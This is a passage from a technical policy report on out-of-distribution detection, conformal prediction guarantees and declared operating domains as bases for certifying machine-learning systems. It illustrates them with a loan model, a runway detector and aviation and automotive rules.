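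Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detector trained only on in-distribution examples can learn to come close to the lowest possible error. They proved this impossible in several scenarios, but noted that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection becomes learnable if familiar and novel inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. Assuming only that the two groups never coincide is not enough, because a finite set of examples cannot show which group occupies the gaps between those examples. Their procedure accepts only points that cannot be novel under the assumptions. Under the distance assumption, these are the points within τ of a training example, so the procedure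 is a nearest-neighbour test with k = 1 and threshold τ. If the bank knew that novel applicants were always more than five years from any familiar age, it could safely accept a 65-year-old.

The same procedure produces the convex hull test if familiar inputs fill a convex region, have a probability density and never coincide with novel ones. Detection is also learnable under these conditions, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution. Both tests have a theoretical justification, but it depends on an assumption about novel inputs that the training data cannot confirm.

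### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that the common detectors fail for a more basic reason, which is that they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's activations are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which class to choose.

In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so the two produced overlapping activations, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Logit-based scores can also make the opposite error, flagging familiar images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, which makes the network unsure of the label.

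To estimate how well any feature-based detector could perform, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images. Even with novel images to train on and a very large network, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a difficult ImageNet test. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most relevant features improved its performance by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one novel dataset made detection worse on others.

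The argument is strongest against using these scores to detect a change in distribution. A regulator may care more about wrong answers, and a network's uncertainty about a label could help identify them. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors, since a model can handle some novel inputs and fail on familiar ones.

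### Training on outliers and other replies

The most direct reply is to show the network examples of novelty during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training objective:

loss = average H(y, p(x)) + α × average H(u, p(x′))

Here x is a familiar example with label y, x′ is an outlier, and u is the distribution that gives every class the same probability. H is cross-entropy, which is small when the network's probabilities match the target, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The network learns to classify familiar inputs and to spread its probability evenly across the classes for outliers.

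In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, outlier exposure achieved a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.3% for maximum softmax probability. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4%, slightly below the nearest-neighbour score's 82.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained a network with an explicit "novel" class. The familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the novel examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then classified bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A regulator who rewarded detection alone could therefore encourage companies to make their models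 less reliable.

Vision-language models make this idea easier to apply, because a developer can list possible novelties in words. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues added names of similar objects that a language model had generated. The best FPR95 was about 51%, and it fell to 6% when they supplied the correct names of the novel objects. The model could distinguish most of these objects once someone had named them, but a developer cannot name every novelty in advance.

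Detectors can also combine scores. De la Jara and colleagues flag an image if any of three measures would be unusual for familiar data. This reduced one detector's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% without using any novel examples, though almost a third of novel images still pass.

### What a regulator would have to specify

Anyone using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection first has to decide what counts as familiar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its intended use, while a European sign that appears in few training images is within that use but still novel to the model. The definition of familiar also has to cover changes in appearance. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred and restyled pictures of known classes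 as familiar, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than 10%.

The rule must also specify the exact network, the layer that supplies the activations, and the formula with its constants. In 7 of 13 comparisons by De la Jara and colleagues, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best. Even adding class names can alter the scores. A company that retrains its model would therefore need to set the threshold again, using a specified sample of familiar inputs held out from training.

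To judge how much the detector misses, the regulator would have to name the kinds of novelty that matter and set a minimum detection rate for each, because an average could hide a complete failure on one. The test data should include whole datasets that the company has never seen, for the reason Lee and Kang found. The regulator would also need to estimate how common novel inputs are in use, since that determines how many alarms are false and what duties an alarm can reasonably trigger.

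With these choices fixed, an alarm from a detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs would mean only that the input scored higher than 95% of a specified sample on one version of one network.

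## What conformal prediction can and cannot guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, derives a threshold from held-out examples, as some applicability domain methods do, but also guarantees an error rate. In its usual form, it replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and does not measure novelty. It works for any model, which makes it attractive as the basis of a legal certificate, but the 90% is an average and applies only to inputs like the held-out ones.

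### From held-out examples to a set of answers

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the bank wants an error rate of 10% for its loan model:

1. The bank keeps 99 past borrowers out of training. These are the calibration examples.
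2. For each of them it computes a score s(x, y) for how badly the model fits what happened. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the model predicted repayment with 95% probability, the score is 0.05 for a borrower who repaid and 0.95 for one who defaulted.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration examples and α is the error rate, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
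4. For a new applicant, it outputs every outcome whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 95% predicted chance of repayment gets the set {repays}. An applicant with a 60% chance gets {repays, defaults}, because neither outcome can be ruled out at this error rate.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples carries no information. If someone shuffled the 99 old files and the new one, nothing in them would then reveal which was new. The new applicant's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is at or below the cut-off. In symbols,

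P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y its true outcome and C(X) the set. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not much more cautious than they need to be.

The guarantee does not require a good model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor model gets larger sets, which may be infinite. They call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, since a bad choice gives valid but useless sets. Too few calibration examples can also make the sets useless. With eight examples and a 10% error rate, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so no cut-off exists and the set has to include every answer.

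The guarantee does not depend on the training data. A model trained on German borrowers can produce valid 90% prediction sets in Portugal if the bank calibrates it on Portuguese borrowers. For a distance-based tier, the reference data are therefore the calibration examples. The bank has no outcomes for applicants it rejected, so its calibration examples are exchangeable with future borrowers it selects in the same way, but not with all applicants.

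### An average over people and samples

The 90% guarantee is an average over new inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. At the bank, a 90% guarantee allows 2,000 wrong sets among 20,000 applications. The sets for all 200 applicants over 70 could be among the wrong ones, even if the calibration examples included people of that age in the right proportion.

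The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the bank might have drawn. Any one sample gives a cut-off that is somewhat too strict or too lenient. With 99 examples and a 10% error rate, long-run coverage (the share of sets that contain the true outcome) follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. About 95% of samples give coverage between 83% and 95%, and nearly half give less than 90%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

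A regulator certifying one bank would care about the sample that bank actually used. The same distribution shows how to adjust the cut-off for this. With 1,000 examples, the usual cut-off is the 901st smallest score. Using the 916th instead gives 95% confidence that long-run coverage is at least 90%.

The bank can also protect particular groups by calibrating each one separately. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this for racial and ethnic groups in medicine, and it works equally well for age bands. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and each needs enough examples. If 1% of 1,000 calibration examples are over 70, the cut-off for that group is the largest of only ten scores. For one in ten samples of that size, the group's coverage would be below 80%.

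### Why no method can promise 90% to each applicant

The 75-year-old applicant would presumably want a guarantee for people exactly like her:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Statisticians call this conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues recount an earlier proof that no method can usefully achieve it without assumptions about the data. Any method that achieves it for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, except values that many people share. This is because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at exactly that x.

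A weaker guarantee would hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to αδ. If a group that large had an error rate above α, it alone would push the overall rate above αδ. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 1% of applicants, the bank would need 99.9% coverage overall, and many of its prediction sets would probably contain both outcomes. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

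Useful guarantees become possible again if they cover only certain groups, such as people within a fixed distance of one another. The rule would then depend on distance again, and on the choice of representation and units. A regulator could also assume that outcomes change smoothly with x, in which case coverage for each x can approach the target as the data grow. But this assumption is hardest to check where there are few data, which is where a distance-based tier is meant to apply.

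### When the new inputs differ

If the new inputs come from a different distribution, their scores are no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the guarantee fails. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model with five features, calibrated it for 90% coverage and tested it on ordinary cases and on a sample that favoured certain values of two features. These are the averages over 5,000 random splits of the data:

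| Test cases | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Standard | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The standard intervals were equally long for ordinary and shifted cases, so their length gave no warning that coverage had fallen.

The weighted method repairs the loss by giving more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new population. Each gets the weight

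w(x) = (how common x is among new inputs) / (how common x is among calibration examples)

which is a likelihood ratio. The example's share of the total is then

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The method treats the new input's own share as an infinitely high score, and sets the cut-off where the shares of the lower scores add up to 1 − α.

Suppose 10 of the 100 borrowers in the calibration data are over 50, but half the applicants in a new country are. Each older borrower gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each younger one a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, so the two groups count equally. Weighting reduces precision, and by a common rule of thumb the 100 weighted examples give only about as much precision as 36 unweighted ones.

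If only one of the 100 were over 50, that borrower's weight would be 50. A new applicant over 50 would have a third of the total weight. Since a third is more than the 10% error rate, the cut-off would be infinite and her set would include every outcome. In this case the lack of evidence does widen the set, and a regulator could use such a set as a trigger for human review.

Weighting requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, so it cannot correct for concept drift. It also requires every kind of new input to have some chance of appearing among the calibration examples. If a bank never lends to anyone over 60, calculating the weight for a 75-year-old would require dividing by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026), a recent weighting method, describes exchangeability as "rarely realistic in practice" but still relies on this second requirement.

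Third, someone has to know the weights or estimate them from many new inputs, whose outcomes are not needed. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration examples and converted its probabilities into weights. One type of classifier gave a probability of 100% in about 2% of cases, which would have made the weights infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 99%. They present the result as a success on a problem with few features. Estimating the weights for photographs would be much harder.

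Recent work tries to guarantee the coverage of weighted prediction sets for one particular calibration sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) does so with a stricter cut-off and extends the analysis to estimated weights. It also shows how conservative a simple safety margin can be. In one example, the weight is about 21 in one region and about 0.99 everywhere else, and a bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

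### A novelty test with a known false alarm rate

The same ranking argument can test whether an input is familiar. The developer takes any novelty score, such as the distance to the nearest neighbours or one of the neural-network scores from the previous section, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration examples look at least as novel as the new applicant, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A rule that flags every applicant with p of 0.05 or less will flag, on average, at most 5% of familiar applicants. The test needs no outcomes, so the bank can include rejected applicants among its calibration examples.

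This p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so a limit of 0.05 has the same meaning for a leverage score and for a nearest-neighbour distance, unlike earlier thresholds such as "three times the average". The units of individual features still matter if they change which cases look most distant.

Conformal prediction guarantees only a limit on the rate of false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues prove this for inputs from the same distribution as the calibration examples in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, which at a 5% threshold would flag about 5% of familiar inputs and about 5% of novel ones. How many novel inputs a detector catches depends on the score. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the applicant has a 3% chance of being familiar. If novel applicants are rare, most of those flagged may still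 be familiar, as they were in the loan example.

A company can limit this problem by testing a batch of inputs together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to screen many p-values, adjusts the cutoff so that on average at most a chosen share of the flags are false. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for conformal p-values, but the procedure needs many calibration examples. With 20,000 applications and a chosen share of 10%, the bank could flag 200 applications only if the 200th lowest p-value was at most 0.001. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, so the bank would need at least 999. With 99, it would flag nobody unless at least 2,000 applications scored higher than every calibration example.

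A regulator placing a whole system in a tier might instead combine a year's p-values to test whether the applicants as a group are familiar. Fisher's method, a common way to combine them, gives too many false alarms here because all the p-values depend on the same calibration examples. Bates and colleagues calculate that a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate actually has a 20.5% rate when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, and that the rate approaches 50% as that ratio grows. A corrected limit solves the problem.

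For single inputs too, the 5% is an average over calibration samples, so a company with an unlucky sample may exceed it year after year. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of samples, such as 95%. In their experiments, the stronger guarantee sometimes made the test catch fewer outliers.

### Conformal sets instead of an applicability domain

Some chemists have proposed that conformal prediction could replace the applicability domain. A user would choose an error rate and receive a set of possible results, without separately judging whether the chemical is inside the domain. Early demonstrations used a few public datasets and presented the method as compatible with the OECD's principles. But valid sets were not always informative. For models that predict a quantity, Carlsson, Eklund and Norinder (2014) reported that many prediction regions were at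 least as wide as the whole range of possible results.

The largest recent test is by Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, who added conformal prediction to more than 100 existing QSAR models without retraining them. They trained a second model to estimate how large the first model's error would be for each molecule, and used the interval

ŷ ± q × σ(x)

where ŷ is the prediction, σ(x) the estimated error and q the conformal cut-off. The intervals are therefore wider for molecules on which the model is likely to do badly. On average across a dataset, they ranged from 5% of the range of known values to slightly more than all of it.

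The models came with their own domain index, which runs from 0 to 1. For models that predict a quantity, coverage was 88.8% for chemicals with a low index and 99.2% for those with a high one, against a target of 90%. Jeliazkova and colleagues take this as evidence that conformal intervals stay reliable even when a low index suggests that the predictions are unreliable. However, the figures combine training and test chemicals, which probably inflates them.

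They then applied 44 of the models to about 500,000 chemicals from a US Environmental Protection Agency inventory. About half of the predictions had an index below 0.5, and for these the average interval spanned 47% of the range of values in the training data. The intervals widened as the index fell, but they treated the true values as unavailable, so they could not check coverage on the kind of chemicals where a regulator would most want to know it.

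In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) checked coverage on less familiar chemicals. They held out whole clusters of similar molecules from public datasets and aimed for 68% coverage. They used a nearest-neighbour score with k = 3 to classify the held-out molecules as inside or outside the applicability domain. Average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside it in 75% of cases. Inside the domain, coverage came close to 68% for several datasets but never reached the target.

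They also used about 22,000 measurements from the agrochemical company Syngenta, testing models on compounds the company had measured later. Inside the domain, coverage exceeded the 68% target in two of four periods and came very close in a third. Outside the domain, it never reached the target. Few of these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of the coverage differences in the public datasets were. Even so, the results are a reason to keep the domain test, because they suggest it can show where a conformal guarantee is likely to fail. *ProQSAR*, a software toolkit from 2026, reports both a domain test and a conformal prediction for each molecule.

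### Answers that nobody can list

The four steps work for a language model if the possible answers form a list, as in a multiple-choice exam. An open question, such as a request for legal advice, has too many acceptable answers to list. A developer could generate 20 candidate answers and calibrate a rule for which to keep, but if all 20 are wrong, no rule can select a correct one. Someone also has to decide what counts as correct for every calibration question.

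Exchangeability is also harder to defend for a general-purpose model. The bank's applicants all fill in the same form, but users of a general-purpose model can ask about anything, and their questions change with the news and as they discover what the model can do. A guarantee calibrated on last year's medical exam questions would not cover a patient who describes her symptoms in her own words.

### What a certificate could support

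A conformal certificate for the loan model could support the claim that, for borrowers selected in the same way as the 1,000 in the calibration file, this version of the model gives sets that contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. With the stricter cut-off, the bank could add that it has 95% confidence in that 90% figure. An auditor with the calibration file could recompute the cut-off by sorting a column of numbers. The certificate should also state how often the set contains both outcomes, because a model that always returns both would pass with 100% coverage.

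Conformal prediction cannot guarantee that a particular loan applicant's prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the true outcome, that coverage will hold in a recession, or that the model is safe for groups missing from the calibration data. Suppose those data include no 75-year-olds, and the model gives a 75-year-old applicant a 95% chance of repayment. Her set is {repays}, exactly as it would be for a 40-year-old with the same prediction, so a rule that sent only two-outcome sets to a loan officer would not send hers.

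The guarantee also counts every error equally, whether it affects a mortgage or a small overdraft. An extension, conformal risk control, can bound an average loss instead, so a regulator could give more weight to serious errors. It still needs exchangeable data, and the losses can still fall mainly on one group.

The novelty test is more useful for a distance-based tier because it lets a regulator set the review burden in advance. A law could require a threshold that sends no more than 5% of ordinary applicants to review on average, and a bank could show that it complies. But the bank could not use the same calculation to show that the review catches the unusual applicants the tier is meant to protect.

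## Certification within a declared operating domain

Engineers of safety-critical machines usually start by writing down the conditions under which a system should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). They then test the system under those conditions and check during use that the conditions still hold. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, gives the example of a model that detects defects in photographs of welds. Experts specified the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted by up to 5 millimetres.

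Anyone can check the limits of a declared operating domain without the training data or a distance score. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) list conditions such as altitude, lighting, weather, a permitted area and permitted hours, for example 10 am to 2 pm. But a declared domain covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. A photograph of a weld with an unfamiliar kind of paint could meet every condition declared for a weld-inspection model and still cause an error.

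### How the declared domain differs from the training data

Dario and colleagues studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight and a single, fully visible runway with standard markings. The aircraft must also be within a cone of permitted positions and angles, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and with at most 10 degrees of roll. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set were inside this cone, so the researchers removed the other 4,344 before training.

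In another respect, the domain was wider than the data. All the training images were synthetic, but a real aircraft would supply photographs, and a photograph of a perfect approach in clear weather meets every condition in the ODD.

A supplier could declare that its loan model is for applicants aged 18 to 80, even though every borrower in the training data is between 25 and 60. A 75-year-old applicant would then be inside the declared domain but far from the training data. A regulator who accepts a declared domain therefore also needs evidence that the training data cover it.

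A list of ranges has the same weakness as the chemists' descriptor box, because it can include combinations that never occur or that nobody has tested. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. Experts find such relations hard to write down, so the researchers derive the domain from recorded operating conditions instead. They reject the convex hull because it may enclose conditions outside the true domain. Their method places a bell-shaped hill on each recorded condition and combines the heights:

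a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Here aᵢ(x) is the height of the i-th hill at x, which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. If two hills have heights of 0.5 and 0.4 at x and the others are negligible, a(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition is inside the domain if a(x) reaches a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal calibration to limit how often the domain excludes ordinary conditions. Engineers can also supply conditions that must stay outside, and the method shrinks nearby hills until those conditions are outside the domain.

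This turns the ODD back into a distance score and reopens the loophole of the 80-year-old borrower. The method merges near-identical records, so a condition recorded once counts as much as one recorded a thousand times. A domain derived only from data also cannot be used to identify conditions that the system will need to handle but the data lack.

### What European aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the most detailed guidance on declared domains for AI. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its AI component, which must be defined in finer detail. For a landing system, the operational domain might specify daylight, and the ODD might specify the corresponding range of image brightness.

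The ODD guides the collection of training data and later provides a reference for monitoring inputs in operation. EASA considers a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good enough data. Applicants should also show that the data represent the domain and that their tests cover all of it. These steps are part of learning assurance, EASA's term for the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises well enough.

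Engineers can trace each function of conventional aviation software to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for behaviour learned from data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about EASA's newest draft, reports that EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for this traceability. An investigator may not be able to explain why a network produced an output, but can determine whether it did so under conditions the developer had declared.

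EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to monitor performance in service and detect deviations. Certified systems could not keep learning during operation, so any update would go through a documented change process. This would help a distance-based rule by keeping the model and its reference data fixed between updates.

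A second proposal will link these general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority could put to an applicant. In shortened form, those most relevant to the domain are:

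| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | What are its boundaries? What should nobody use the system for? |
| Data coverage | How did the applicant select and label the data? Are they representative? |
| Testing | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions? |
| Monitoring | How will the operator detect data drift and declining performance? |

The questions include no distance score or threshold. How much evidence EASA expects depends mainly on the system's authority to act and how a failure would affect safety. EASA also says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A declared domain therefore limits the conditions for which the evidence counts, but does not determine an aviation system's tier.

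Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reports that EASA may first approve AI for runway-overrun alerts, then for traffic detection. Both tasks are narrow, so their operating domains should be easier to define.

### How well monitors work on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues placed three monitors around the runway detector to test what happens when software enforces a declared domain. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted cone. The training-data monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The activation monitor checks for unusual values inside the network.

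The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of them. The error rates among rejected and accepted images follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
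| Activations | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the images with errors. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of them. The ODD monitor alone was hardly better than chance, because the detector did almost as well outside the permitted cone as inside it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

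An ODD that predicts errors poorly can still be worth enforcing, because it marks where the developer has taken responsibility for the system's performance. However, software can enforce only the conditions it can measure. The landing ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor received no weather data. Adding artificial fog to the images did not change the aircraft's recorded position and angles, so this monitor could not react. The training-data monitor rejected about 95% of the images with the heaviest fog. Comparing inputs with the training data can therefore help enforce a written condition that no sensor checks directly.

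### What a vehicle must do when it leaves its domain

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving, where leaving the domain has immediate consequences. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the approach of ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, as defining the ODD, detecting when the vehicle has left it, and triggering a safe fallback.

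To get a permit to deploy driverless cars in California, a manufacturer must propose an operational design domain (ODD) in its application and certify that the cars cannot drive autonomously outside it.

The required fallback depends on whether a driver is available. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. A robotaxi has no driver, so it must reach a safe state by itself.

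Some boundaries of an operating domain, such as the edge of a mapped area, are easy to anticipate, but a car can cross others suddenly, as when it drives into fog. The car must then operate outside its domain at least until it has stopped, so the manufacturer has to test the fallback under conditions in which it would not allow normal driving. A bank has an easier task because it can hold an unusual application for a few days until a loan officer reads it, without putting anyone in danger.

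### Intended use and drift in medical devices

The closest equivalent to an ODD for a medical device is its intended use, for example "to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults". The manufacturer writes this statement, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use. But the statement mainly limits what the manufacturer may claim. Doctors in the United States may generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they judge it appropriate, and the software might still analyse a child's X-ray.

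An intended use can also be much wider than the training data. A device labelled for adults, for example, may be used at hospitals whose scanners, patient populations and disease rates differ from those in the data. The device can therefore fail to generalise even when everyone follows its label.

Drift can cause the same problem later, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring how AI devices perform after release. US law also lets a manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance, such as retraining a model on images from new scanners. A manufacturer that discovers drift can then make a planned repair instead of filing a new application or facing a ban.

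### Comparing batches of inputs with the training data

A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, but it can examine the inputs immediately. SafeML, a method that Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the distribution of a batch of new inputs with that of the training data. True labels are not available during use, so the method groups new inputs by the class the model predicts. Depending on the size of the difference, the system can accept the model's results, collect more data or call in a person.

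SafeML can use several statistical distances. One of the simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = largest value of |F_train(v) − F_new(v)|

where F(v) is the share of examples with a value of v or less. If 50% of a bank's past borrowers but only 30% of this month's applicants are 40 or younger, and the gap is no larger at any other age, D is 0.2. Another option, the Wasserstein distance, measures the area between the two curves and so also reflects how many years the ages have moved.

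Like other system-level measures, such comparisons can overlook small groups. Suppose 1% of applicants are 75 and the rest have the same ages as past borrowers. D is then only about 0.01. With 10,000 training records, the usual test at the 5% level requires a gap of at least 0.0136, however many new applications the bank collects, so it would usually miss the 75-year-olds.

With very large datasets, the test has the opposite problem. If the training data and the new batch each contain a million records, a gap of 0.002 is statistically significant even if it makes no difference to the model's accuracy. A significance test is therefore a bad way to set a legal threshold, because the size of the gap it allows depends on the number of records and not on the risk.

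The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany has tried to connect distance to risk by fitting a curve that relates statistical distance to error rate. A developer can produce the curve by altering held-out data in stages and measuring the distance and error rate at each stage. During use, the curve converts the distance of a new batch into an expected error rate. This would let a regulator set a limit on expected error, which is easier to justify than a limit on the distance itself.

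The curve holds only if future changes affect the model in the same way as those used to fit it. The tests by Dario and colleagues suggest that this is a serious restriction. They altered the runway images in several ways and recorded how many the training-data monitor rejected and how many caused errors:

| Alteration | Images rejected as unlike the training data | Images with errors |
|---|---|---|
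| Heaviest fog | 95% | 29% |
| Medium frosted blur | 19% | 39% |
| Heaviest noise | 100% | 82% |

The monitor rejected a far smaller share of images with frosted blur than with fog, but blur caused more errors. A curve fitted to fog would therefore have badly underestimated the errors from blur. The share of rejected images is not itself a SafeML distance, but this result shows the difficulty of predicting errors from one.

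### A domain that includes how often each condition occurs

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with scientific partners since 2019. A 2025 white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explains the catalogue's central requirement that developers define the application domain statistically, so that it is clear what counts as a random sample from it. The system is tested on independently sampled data, and the performance it must reach depends on the risk.

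An ordinary ODD lists the permitted conditions but does not have to state how common they are, which can change the average error. Suppose a loan model is wrong for 2% of applicants under 70 and 20% of those over 70. Its overall error rate is about 2.2% at a bank where 1% of applicants are over 70, and 11% at a bank where half are. Both banks could use the same written domain of "applicants aged 18 to 80", but a certificate for one would be misleading for the other.

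Once the domain is defined statistically, the amount of evidence required is easy to calculate. If a model makes no errors on 59 random cases from the domain, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299 cases without an error. These error rates are averages across the domain, so the catalogue would need separate samples to protect applicants over 70.

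The white paper also lists problems that auditors have found, including badly defined domains, missing controls for drift, and test data that overlap with the training data. Such overlap can make a model look reliable simply because it has memorised the answers.

### An acceptable failure rate set by an authority

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set two values before anyone tests the system. The first, δ, is the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the second, ε, is the range of input variations within which the system must keep working. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass if this bound was no higher than δ. Anyone could repeat the test without access to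 the model's internals.

The test uses two existing methods. RoMA examines a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian:

1. It creates many randomly altered copies within the range ε.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, and if necessary transforms them.
4. It uses the fitted distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set confidence limit.

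For example, if the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a limit of 0.5 is three standard deviations above that average, so the estimated failure probability is about 0.13%. The second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. These networks are far smaller than those that analyse camera images.

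Levy and Perl describe how the procedure would apply to an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They take δ from aviation, at one failure per billion hours, and divide it among three causes:

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ δ

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of failure under glare, with a scratched lens and with sensor noise, and each w is how often the corresponding condition occurs. The case study describes these steps but reports no measured failure rates.

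It is doubtful that anyone could complete the test at this limit. The margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

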